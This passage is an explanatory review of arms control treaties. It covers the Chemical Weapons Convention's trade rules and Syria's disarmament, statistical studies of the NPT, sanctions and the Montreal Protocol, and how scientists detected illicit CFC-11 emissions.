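India refused to join the NPT but ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1996. It then admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons. By 2009 it had destroyed 1,044 tonnes of mustard agent, according to the Arms Control Association. Joining was probably easier because the CWC, unlike the NPT, applies the same rules to every member. Chemical weapons were also less useful to India than to most holdouts, because it had already tested a nuclear device.

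By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stocks, over 70,000 tonnes, most of them Russian or American. The convention has had less success with governments that want chemical weapons to use against a particular enemy. Like the Montreal Protocol, it restricts trade with non-members, but the restrictions cover few goods that a non-member would miss.

### What outsiders cannot buy

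The convention's three schedules of chemicals determine what members may sell to a non-party. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by two OPCW officials for the World Trade Organization (Rautenbach and Kumar), explains the rules. The table adds US government estimates of how many American businesses each category covered in 1997, taken from FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's advice to its clients.

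| Category | Examples | American businesses, 1997 | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | About 10 | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | About 100 | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | About 1,000 | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial compounds | About 3,000 | No restriction |

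Non-members lose almost no trade because of the Schedule 1 ban. Even members may trade these chemicals only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. They must notify the OPCW 30 days before each transfer, and no member may hold more than a tonne in total.

The Schedule 2 ban has more effect on business because members may neither sell these chemicals to non-parties nor buy them from non-parties. It exempts dilute mixtures and consumer goods in retail packaging. For the first three years, members could still sell to non-parties that provided an end-use certificate, which gave holdouts time to join before they lost their suppliers.

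For Schedule 3 chemicals, the buyer's government has to name the end users and certify that the chemicals are for peaceful use and won't be resold. This is a modest obstacle, since a government planning to make weapons could lie. The rules are therefore weakest for the chemicals that industry uses most. The Montreal Protocol's ban was harder to ignore because it covered CFCs, which any country with refrigerators needed.

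Supplier controls cover some of what the convention leaves out. The main chemical exporters formed the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Western companies had unwittingly helped weapons programmes in Iraq, Libya and Syria, according to NTI's *CW Nonproliferation*. The group's list includes more than 20 chemicals that the convention's schedules omit, as well as equipment, which the convention does not control. Members also agree to consult each other before approving a sale another member has refused, so that a buyer cannot simply go to another supplier.

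The group has no means of enforcement, and China and Russia don't belong to it. Applying its list also requires judgement, because most of the chemicals have ordinary uses. In January 2012, ten months into Syria's uprising, Britain licensed the sale to a Syrian company of two listed fluorides that can be used to make sarin. Britain revoked the licences that summer because of new European sanctions, before the company had received any of the chemicals.

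### The United States joins at the last moment

The best evidence that exporters feared exclusion comes from the United States, which had signed the convention in 1993 but still needed two thirds of the Senate to approve it. The convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, so senators knew the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997. If they did not approve it by then, the United States would face the restrictions on non-parties that its diplomats had helped to write.

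The Chemical Manufacturers Association told senators that staying out of the treaty could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports. That was about 1 per cent of the industry's total exports of about $60 billion. The penalty was large enough to worry the companies that made the affected chemicals, but no government would give up a weapon it valued to avoid a loss of that size.

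The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. Eight fewer votes would have defeated it, so the industry's lobbying could have been decisive by persuading only eight senators. But senators had other reasons to support it. Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do the same. Two Republican presidents had negotiated it, and well-known retired generals supported it. The Republican leader in the Senate, Trent Lott, voted for it after President Clinton promised in writing to withdraw from the treaty if other members used it to spread weapons technology.

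The manufacturers had reasons beyond the $600 million to support the treaty. They had helped negotiators design the inspections and wanted to distance their industry from poison gas. The law firm listed trade secrets and inspections by foreigners as companies' most troublesome concerns, and called trade restrictions less serious. But it was describing companies inside the treaty, which would lose only their customers in non-party states, so its advice doesn't show that companies were unconcerned about being outside. The advice does show that the industry's leaders were lobbying for a treaty that would burden their own members. Even makers of ballpoint pens might have to report to the government, because some ink solvents can also be used to make mustard gas.

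The trade rule probably helped the treaty pass, but mostly by giving businesses a reason to support what many senators already favoured. Barrett's models do not include this kind of influence.

Opponents led by Senator Jesse Helms argued that the treaty was worthless without the most dangerous states. They proposed a condition that would have kept the United States out until countries such as Iraq, North Korea and Syria had joined, but the Senate removed it. North Korea has never joined, so the condition would have let one holdout keep the United States out to this day. China completed its ratification on the same day as the United States, and Iran, Pakistan and Russia followed by the end of the year. The timing fits a tipping point, although Iran, for one, had its own reasons to join after suffering Iraq's gas attacks.

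American membership came with concessions that could weaken the treaty. BIS's *About the CWC*, a Commerce Department guide, mentions a Senate condition requiring the president to certify that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not significantly harming legitimate business. Congress did not pass a law to carry out the treaty until 1998. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Any other member that wants to obstruct inspectors can point to these exceptions. Barrett saw the same trade-off in the Kyoto Protocol.

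### Syria joins to avoid an attack

Syria stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for twenty years because it saw chemical weapons as its answer to Israel's nuclear arsenal, and the trade restrictions did not change its mind. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Obama prepared to bomb Syrian government targets. Russia, President Assad's main protector, then negotiated a deal with the United States under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria filed its accession on 14 September, the day the two powers announced the deal. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) attributes Syria's decision to join to pressure from Russia and the United States and to its wish to avoid airstrikes.

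The threat was less certain than it looked, because Britain's parliament had voted against taking part and the US Congress seemed likely to refuse its approval. But Assad could not be sure an attack wouldn't come, and a Russian guarantee made the deal safer for him than a purely American promise would have. The threat of force and the influence of Russia, Syria's patron, persuaded him within weeks, after thirteen years of trade restrictions had failed to.

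Under the deal, international teams shipped Syria's declared chemicals out of the country during the civil war, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Yet the attacks continued. According to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW repeatedly concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, which Syria and Russia denied. The worst cases included a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and the use of chlorine in Douma in 2018. The United States responded to both with airstrikes. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules, because people need it to treat water,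 but using it as a weapon is still a violation.

Inspectors meanwhile found so many gaps in Syria's declaration that they could never confirm it. They raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by May 2026. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify the sites behind three attacks in March 2017 and settle the open questions, but Syria did none of this.

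Newsday (2026) reported that the suspension of Syria's rights in April 2021 was the first such sanction on any member. According to OPCW (2025), Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the organisation. Losing its vote was unlikely to worry a government that had survived two rounds of American airstrikes. The convention would also have allowed members to restrict Syria's trading rights. Heavier measures required action by the UN Security Council, where Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over chemical weapons in 2017.

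Syria fits Verdier's model of a state that joins and cheats in secret. Assad avoided the punishment for staying out by giving up what foreign governments already knew about, and kept much of what they couldn't locate.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad's government fell in December 2024. Israel soon bombed known chemical weapons sites, and its foreign minister said the aim was to keep the weapons out of "the hands of radicals". Syria's new government invited the inspectors in "after more than 11 years of obstruction", according to the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

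By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 sites in Syria since March 2025, interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents. Samples from barrels buried at one site contained chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from another site, near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors had to leave the country on 17 March 2026 because of the war with Iran, but they returned that spring.

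In early May, Syrian and OPCW teams made their largest discovery. Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered* reported that they found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, together with ingredients for sarin. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria declared them the next month, along with another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

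The members had said they would restore Syria's rights only after it had completed everything they demanded in 2020. In November 2025 they let the Council decide instead, "taking into account any progress made". The OPCW's report of May 2026 listed none of the demands as complete. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026), the Council still restored the rights by consensus in July, on a proposal that Qatar submitted and 66 other states sponsored.

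This retreat was sensible because the new government had inherited the breach, and holding it to the original terms might have discouraged the cooperation that was producing results. The government might also have been unable to meet those terms. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted the country's declaration would ever be completely accurate. The people who knew where things were may have fled or died, and airstrikes have damaged some of the evidence.

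In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, as an American diplomat told the Security Council in September (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). At the same meeting Syria's representative complained that Israeli attacks had stopped some of the work completely. In early November inspectors identified more suspected equipment (Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026)). Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November (Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026)).

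Assad declared only 26 chemical weapons sites, but 100 or more are suspected. At the pace of the first fourteen months, visiting another 80 of them would take almost five years, though Syria and the OPCW have agreed to work faster.

From 2013, the convention gave inspectors a legal right to look for these undeclared weapons, but they found the main cache only after a rebel army had replaced the government. The 2013 deal did work well for the chemicals Assad declared. It removed them from a country where Islamic State soon held large areas, and without it Assad would have had far more sarin to use.

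### Why Egypt, Israel and North Korea stay out

Egypt and Israel each justify staying out of the convention by pointing to other arsenals in the region. Egypt says it will not join while Israel remains outside the NPT. Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, and keeping a chemical option gives it leverage against a nuclear-armed neighbour. Israel signed the convention in 1993, when a regional peace seemed possible, but has declined to ratify it, citing the chemical weapons of hostile neighbours. NTI says analysts suspect Israel has some chemical weapons capability.

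Syria's disarmament weakens Israel's argument but doesn't address Egypt's complaint, which is about nuclear weapons. Egypt could still refuse to join the CWC even if Israel ratified it, because a chemical weapons treaty can't offer Egypt what it wants. A ban on buying thiodiglycol also matters little to either government compared with its security.

Other governments could apply more pressure than the treaty does. The United States gives Israel about $3.8 billion a year in military aid and Egypt about $1.3 billion, but it has not made either country's aid conditional on joining the treaty. It evidently values both relationships more than universal membership, and it treated Pakistan's nuclear programme similarly.

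North Korea denies having chemical weapons. South Korea's defence ministry estimates that the North has between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes, two to four times what Syria declared. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport by smearing the nerve agent VX on his face. UN sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons already forbid most of its trade, so the CWC's restrictions add almost nothing. Threats of force are also less believable than they were against Syria, because North Korea could retaliate with artillery and nuclear weapons.

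### Members without the necessary laws

The trade restrictions also depend on members making their companies obey them, and many lack the laws to do this. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) counted 128 members whose laws covered all the basic requirements in July 2023. Another 33 had laws covering some of them, and 32 had none, including Afghanistan, Haiti and Kenya.

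Only 136 of the 193 members fully prohibited the dealings in scheduled chemicals that the convention forbids, such as selling Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party, and 11 did so in part. Nearly every member had named an office to deal with the OPCW, but the other 46 had no national law written to prevent such sales, and so none under which to prosecute a trader who made one.

Most of these countries have little chemical industry, so the gap matters less than one would expect from their number. But a middleman can operate without a factory, using only a bank account and a warehouse. A holdout could buy through a company in a member state with no implementing law, and the original exporter would believe it was selling to a legitimate customer.

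The OPCW tries to catch chemicals being diverted to weapons programmes by comparing what exporting and importing countries report, but the figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Rautenbach and Kumar mention clerical errors, confusion over units, and shipments that leave in December and arrive in January. Countries also differ in how they count mixtures. A diverted shipment could therefore look much like a paperwork mistake. When the figures don't match, the OPCW writes to both governments and asks them to resolve the discrepancy.

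### Accusations against Russia

Russia had the largest declared stock of any OPCW member, 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling the discarded container. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. The OPCW confirmed which chemical it was but did not say who had used it.

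Western governments also blamed Russia for poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. The OPCW has found tear gas in samples from the front, and the convention forbids using it as a method of warfare. Russia denies all these accusations and has made its own against Ukraine. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) called the worldwide growth in such allegations "of great concern".

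The members have responded mildly. In 2019 they added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect, and in November 2023 they did not re-elect Russia to the Executive Council. But they have not suspended Russia's rights, as they did Syria's. One reason is that UN and OPCW investigators formally blamed Syria's government, whereas the public cases against Russia rest largely on the findings of its adversaries. The difference also supports Chayes and Chayes's complaint that strong states can use penalties only against weak ones.

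The convention lets any member test accusations like these by requesting a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused government cannot refuse, although it can cover sensitive equipment and limit access to parts of the site. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members). As written, this procedure is much stronger than anything in the Montreal Protocol or the NPT.

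No member had requested a challenge inspection by around 2015, according to NTI, and none is known to have done so since. Some analysts value the procedure as a deterrent, since a member that cheats can never be sure that no one will request an inspection. But an accuser has to name a site, which may reveal how its spies found it, and if inspectors find nothing there, the accused can claim to be innocent. The accuser also risks facing a request for an inspection in return.

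In 2018 Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples from Salisbury but did not ask it to inspect anything in Russia. Inspectors would have had little chance of finding the source, because a few grams of nerve agent are enough for an assassination and a small laboratory can make that much.

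## Statistical studies of who joins and who complies

Historians tend to write about states that came close to building a nuclear bomb or bargained hard over a treaty. Most countries did neither, and statistical studies include them by comparing treaty members with non-members worldwide. Several of these studies attribute large effects to treaties and sanctions, but their estimates are less precise than they look because governments choose whether to join a treaty and whether to risk a penalty.

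### Why the comparison is difficult

Treaty members can be less likely than non-members to start a nuclear weapons programme even if the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Suppose that 10 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and that five of those ten will start a programme whatever they sign. The 90 uninterested countries join a treaty, as do two of the ten. If one of those two starts a programme, there is one programme among the 92 members and four among the eight countries outside. Members then appear 46 times less likely to start a programme.

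*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three kinds of government that look the same in the data. One never wanted a bomb and joined gladly. Another wanted one but gave in to its allies. A third inherited its membership from earlier leaders, regrets it, and fears that leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the governments that want a bomb, but all of them have a reason to say they never wanted one. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts scholars' explanations for joining into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. Most of these factors could also affect how much a government wants a bomb, which makes the effect of membership hard to isolate.

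Penalties create a different problem, because when a threat works, the penalty is never imposed and the success goes unrecorded. In a hypothetical case, 20 governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions stops 16 of them. The other four go ahead, and sanctions then persuade one to give up. The policy has stopped 17 of the 20 governments, but a record of imposed sanctions shows only one success in four attempts. A stronger threat might deter two more governments and leave only the two most determined, whom no sanctions would move. It would raise the number stopped to 18 but lower the recorded success rate to zero.

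Assigning treaty membership and threats at random would avoid both problems, but no government would agree to that, so researchers have to correct for the differences between countries as well as they can.

### Did countries influence each other over the Montreal Protocol?

In Barrett's model of a trade ban, each country's decision on whether to join depends on how many others have joined. Two studies looked for this effect in the ratification of the Montreal Protocol.

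Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, analysed ratification as a yes-or-no choice using a correlated probit model. An ordinary probit model estimates each country's chance of ratifying from its own characteristics, assuming that countries decide independently. The correlated version also tests whether countries' decisions are related in ways those characteristics don't explain. If countries were free riding, ratification by some should have made others less likely to ratify. Beron and colleagues rejected free riding as the reason for not ratifying and found little sign that nations influenced each other.

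This result fits poorly with the usual account of the trade ban, in which early members drew in the rest, but it doesn't refute it. As membership grows, the temptation to free ride makes a country less willing to join, while a trade ban makes it more willing. If the two effects were about equally strong, a researcher would find no overall influence even though both were at work. The ban may itself have made free riding unattractive. A model of whether countries joined also ignores when they joined, which matters a great deal if the account depends on a tipping point.

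*Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate how they influenced each other's decisions. In its model, governments decide in every period whether to join, the net benefit of membership grows over time, and one country's ratification can either hasten or delay the next. Suppose country A joined in 1990 and country B in 1991. B may have joined because A did, when it would otherwise have waited until 1994, or because a cheap substitute for CFCs came on the market in 1991. The dates are the same in both cases, so the estimate depends on what the model assumes about how the benefits of joining grow. Wagner also ran simulations to explore which mechanisms could make countries' decisions depend on each other.

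Neither study supports the claim that the trade ban led countries to join. The finding by Beron and colleagues is some evidence against it. Wagner's method can estimate how strongly ratifications affected each other, but even a strong positive effect would not by itself show that the ban was the cause, because a larger membership also meant a larger market for substitutes, which should have made them cheaper for the next country to join.

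### Trade agreements and the ozone treaty

*Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023), a later study for the World Bank, comes closer to testing the effects of trade. It examines regional trade agreements, which lower trade barriers among a few countries, and counts 44 that required members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Montreal Protocol. The earliest, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994.

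Lundberg and colleagues first asked whether countries with more trade agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments sooner, since a country that stays out of an amendment risks losing trade in the chemicals the amendment controls. The table shows the estimated increase in a country's chance of ratifying in a given year.

| Amendment | For each trade agreement | For each agreement with an ozone clause, in addition |
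|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal (1997) | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing (1999) | 8–48% | 16–77% |

These increases are relative, so a country with a 20 per cent chance of ratifying the London Amendment in a given year would have a 27 to 29 per cent chance with one more trade agreement. The ranges come from two statistical methods, and for the ozone clauses only one gave statistically significant results. All the estimates point in the same direction, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

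This is the best statistical support for the view that governments joined to protect their trade, but it is indirect. A government that signs many trade agreements may simply be better at getting treaties through its legislature. Lundberg and colleagues also left out the original 1987 treaty, because most countries had joined it before any trade agreement contained an ozone clause. Their results therefore can't show whether the trade ban led South Korea or any other country to join in the early 1990s.

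They then compared each signatory's consumption of the controlled chemicals, relative to its limit under the Protocol, in the three years before and after signing, for 265 trade agreements. Countries that signed an agreement without an ozone clause increased their CFC consumption by about 980 tonnes relative to the limit, and their halon consumption by about 97 tonnes (both weighted by damage to ozone). On average, countries had been about 1,400 tonnes below their CFC limits, so they used up much of that margin but stayed within the rules. None of the other five groups of chemicals showed a clear rise, and consumption of HCFCs fell.

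Ozone clauses in trade agreements more than cancelled the increase in CFCs and roughly cancelled the increase in halons. Surprisingly, being able to enforce the clause through the trade agreement's dispute procedure made little difference for either chemical group. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that most countries were already complying, so there was nothing to enforce, and that the Montreal Protocol was binding anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call this another case where the obligations were easy to meet, so high compliance is little evidence about whether enforcement matters.

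The clauses may also be getting credit for the effects of technology transfer. More than half of the 44 agreements involve the United States, Canada or the European Union, whose companies could bring newer equipment with them, and Lundberg and colleagues think this probably helped. A more basic weakness is that the consumption figures come from governments, so any CFCs a factory hid from its own ministry would not appear in the data.

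The study also found that when a country's HCFC limit fell by 1 per cent, its HFC emissions rose by roughly 0.2 per cent. Companies had switched to HFCs, which the Protocol did not cover until 2016. Trade agreements made this response stronger, but the clauses didn't clearly change it.

### Does NPT membership make a state less likely to seek the bomb?

Sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts see the NPT as a result of countries' lack of interest in nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out this view, in which the treaty attracts states that already have little interest in the weapons and does not restrain them. Earlier statistical studies did not settle the question. Of 13 that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant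 link.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for selection. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on its known characteristics. They then matched members with non-members that had a similar estimated chance of joining and resembled them in other ways. If the match is good, the non-member's behavior shows roughly what the member would have done without the treaty.

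CSIS reports estimates that countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members.

Matching accounts only for factors that researchers can measure. A president's private wish for a bomb affects both whether a country joins the treaty and whether it builds one, and presidents try to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that the effect of hidden factors would have to be quite strong to reverse their result, but the effect of a secret desire for nuclear weapons could well be that strong. Their result could also understate how much the treaty restrained governments that joined in good faith, if many others joined as cover for weapons programmes. South Korea had a weapons programme when it ratified the treaty.

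CSIS judges this the most credible statistical answer so far, and adds that the question may have no definite answer. The estimate makes it harder to believe that the treaty had no effect. It is weaker evidence that membership cuts the risk by five sixths, as the two percentages imply if taken literally.

A treaty would have some use even if it only showed which states already intended to comply, without changing what any of them did. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that a refusal to join can be a sign that a government wants to keep the nuclear option, as they say it was for India. This selection makes it harder to estimate a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, but it helps intelligence agencies decide which states to watch. Watching only the states that refused would have missed South Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation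 Treaty in 1975 while pursuing nuclear weapons.

### Sanctions that deter before anyone imposes them

Sanctions imposed on nuclear programmes already under way have rarely succeeded. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found only three successes in 22 cases, according to Fuhrmann's review of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*. Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging speed limits by counting tickets, because the count leaves out states that were deterred by the threat of sanctions, just as tickets leave out drivers who slowed down.

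Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, examined whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The United States made this threat credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote penalties for proliferation into law. If the threat worked, states that relied heavily on the United States should have stopped starting programmes after that, while states with little to lose carried on. Miller tested this using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. As predicted, states began fewer programmes, and those that still pursued the bomb had inward-looking governments over which sanctions had little influence.

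The few successes of imposed sanctions also fit this account. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the new laws, when they had no strong reason to expect punishment. In Iraq and, for a time, Iran, the penalties were broader and more costly than the government had expected. Sanctions can therefore change a government's mind after a programme has begun, but mostly when they come as a surprise.

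States dependent on the United States often had its protection as well, so they may have held back because they had less need of a bomb rather than because they feared sanctions. Miller's measure of dependence does not fully separate these explanations, because it includes American troops, who protect a state but whom the state could also lose. Many of these states already had American protection before the late 1970s, so protection alone does not easily explain a change at that time. But the main nuclear exporters were also tightening their controls in those years, as Julia Macdonald notes in the same roundtable. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the periods before and after 1976 may credit sanctions with some of the NPT's effect, although the pattern stayed similar when Miller accounted for NPT membership.

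Miller also concluded that rewards work less well than sanctions, but Andrew Coe disputes this in his review. France and Pakistan kept their programmes despite American inducements, but both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped, so their cases don't show how well conditional rewards work. The dispute matters for the comparison with the Montreal Protocol, which China and India joined after securing the rewards they had asked for.

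A threat of sanctions also needs a believable promise to spare governments that comply. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argues that the United States has punished adversaries even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes, citing Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. A government that expects sanctions whatever it does has little reason to give up its programme. If this is right, Miller's results, which end in 2000, may overstate what the same threats could achieve now.

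### Whether violations spread

Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, asked why compliance with the same treaty rises and falls over time. He argued that when a government benefits from restraint only if others show restraint too, it watches how many of them are cheating. Each government would rather cheat if compliance by others fell below a certain level, and every discovered violation lowers its estimate of how many are complying.

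A few violations of a treaty can lead to many more. Suppose that a treaty has 100 members, of which five comply only if at least 96 members do, ten comply only if at least 92 do, and the other 85 comply whatever happens. If three of those 85 cheat for reasons of their own, 97 members still comply and nobody follows the cheats. If five cheat, only 95 comply, so the five members that require 96 stop complying. That leaves 90, so the ten that require 92 stop too. The two extra violations therefore reduce the number of compliant members from 97 to 80.

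Kaplow tested the idea on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation rules and found strong support for it. *Compliance* (2022), a chapter in his book on the NPT, makes the same case with data on members' weapons programmes and with Japan's recurring debates over whether to build a bomb.

The mechanism is plausible, but a shared cause could also explain the evidence for it. Anything that makes nuclear weapons less attractive everywhere, such as the end of a rivalry between great powers, will reduce violations both now and a few years later, and researchers could mistake this for governments copying each other. Governments also react to the violations they know about, whereas a data set includes programmes discovered only later. Before 1991, for example, few governments knew how far Iraq's programme had advanced. The number of violators is also small, with only six members seeking nuclear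 weapons even at the treaty's weakest point.

If Kaplow is right, exposing a violation makes other members doubt the bargain. Peh and Park count it as a success when inspectors expose a violation, because other governments can then respond. Both can be true, and which effect is stronger probably depends on whether governments respond quickly, which they did not do when North Korea announced its withdrawal.

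### Treaties in general

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties on many subjects and pooled the results of the 82 judged stronger. Most treaties had not achieved their aims, with the exception of those on trade and finance. For the others, including environmental and security treaties, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results.

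This supports Downs and his colleagues against Chayes and Chayes. But governments write the enforcement clauses themselves, and they may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. They may also insist on easier targets, as Barrett warned, so a treaty with penalties might meet its aims because its members had chosen modest ones. Pooling treaties also hides exceptions. A treaty that stopped five countries from building a nuclear bomb and changed nothing in 150 others would have a tiny average effect but still be well worth having.

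### Where the results conflict

Some of these studies disagree less than they seem to. Beron and colleagues found little influence between countries in decisions about the original treaty, while Lundberg and colleagues found that trade ties hastened ratification of later amendments. Both can be right, because the decisions were different and a country can respond to its trading partners without responding to the membership as a whole. Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement helped. Lundberg and colleagues found that it didn't matter, but most of the countries they studied were already under their limits, and penalties are most likely to matter where members are tempted to break the rules.

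The nuclear studies are harder to reconcile because they offer different explanations for the same events. Governments started fewer weapons programmes after the 1970s. Fuhrmann and Lupu credit the treaty and Miller credits American sanctions, while supplier controls and collusion between the superpowers could explain part of the decline. All four grew stronger within about ten years of each other and often affected the same countries. Researchers can include several of them in one equation, but separating their effects requires countries that experienced one without the others, and there are few such countries.

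Statistical studies of nuclear proliferation have less evidence than their number of observations suggests. A data set covering 150 countries for 50 years has 7,500 country-years, but only a little over 30 states have ever explored nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. Most of the observations record a country taking no step toward nuclear weapons, as in the year before. CSIS warns that recoding a few events can change a study's main finding.

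South Korea started its nuclear weapons programme before it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued it for more than a year afterwards. A researcher who counts only the year in which each programme started will record South Korea as a non-member that sought the bomb, while one who counts every year of pursuit will also record it as a member that did. Both choices are defensible, but so few countries have sought nuclear weapons that the choice could noticeably change the treaty's estimated effect.

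## Detection: how secret producers were found

Treaty statistics can include only violations that somebody has discovered, and discovery can take years. Foam makers in China used a banned CFC for about five years before scientists reported the rise in emissions. Iraq worked secretly on a nuclear bomb for about nine years, and a private network sold nuclear technology for about sixteen. None of these cases was discovered through a treaty's routine reports or inspections.

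### A banned gas that stopped disappearing

CFC-11 was once commonly used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required every country to stop making it by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak it, but scientists expected these emissions to shrink each year.

In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen rather than fallen. They estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, a difference of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

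The estimate comes from comparing how much CFC-11 breaks down each year with how much the total in the atmosphere falls. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys roughly 2 per cent of the world's CFC-11 each year, so without new emissions the total would fall by about that much. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.8 per cent a year. If the atmosphere held 1,000 tonnes, 20 tonnes would have broken down in a year while the total fell by 8, so 12 tonnes must have been emitted. From 2014 to 2018 the decline slowed to 0.5 per cent a year, which implies emissions of about 15 tonnes, a quarter more than before. Montzka and colleagues found the same increase with a fuller model.

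A change in the winds could also slow the decline by carrying less of the gas up to where sunlight destroys it. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, as expected if emissions had risen in the north, where most industry is. Simulations with changing winds and constant emissions did not reproduce this growth, though they suggested that winds might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

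Old buildings were another possible source, since demolishing them breaks up foam that contains CFC-11. But this would explain the figures only if the share of stored CFC-11 escaping each year had doubled in 15 years, and emissions in the United States, which has many such buildings, seemed to be falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

### How a few stations located the source

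Remote stations are good for measuring the world's total emissions because the air that reaches them is well mixed, but this mixing also makes it hard to tell where a gas came from. A first hint came from the observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which receives some polluted air from eastern Asia each autumn. After 2012, its CFC-11 readings began to rise and fall together with those of other industrial gases from that region.

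Scientists narrowed the search using two stations much closer to China: Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Both receive clean ocean air on some days and industrial plumes on others. Scientists use weather records to calculate where the air has been. If CFC-11 jumps when the air has crossed Shandong province but stays flat when it has crossed Japan, Shandong is a suspected source. A single plume could have picked up the gas anywhere along its path, but over years, plumes arrive from different directions and their paths cross, which helps narrow down the source. A computer then adjusts a map of emissions until the simulated readings match the measured ones.

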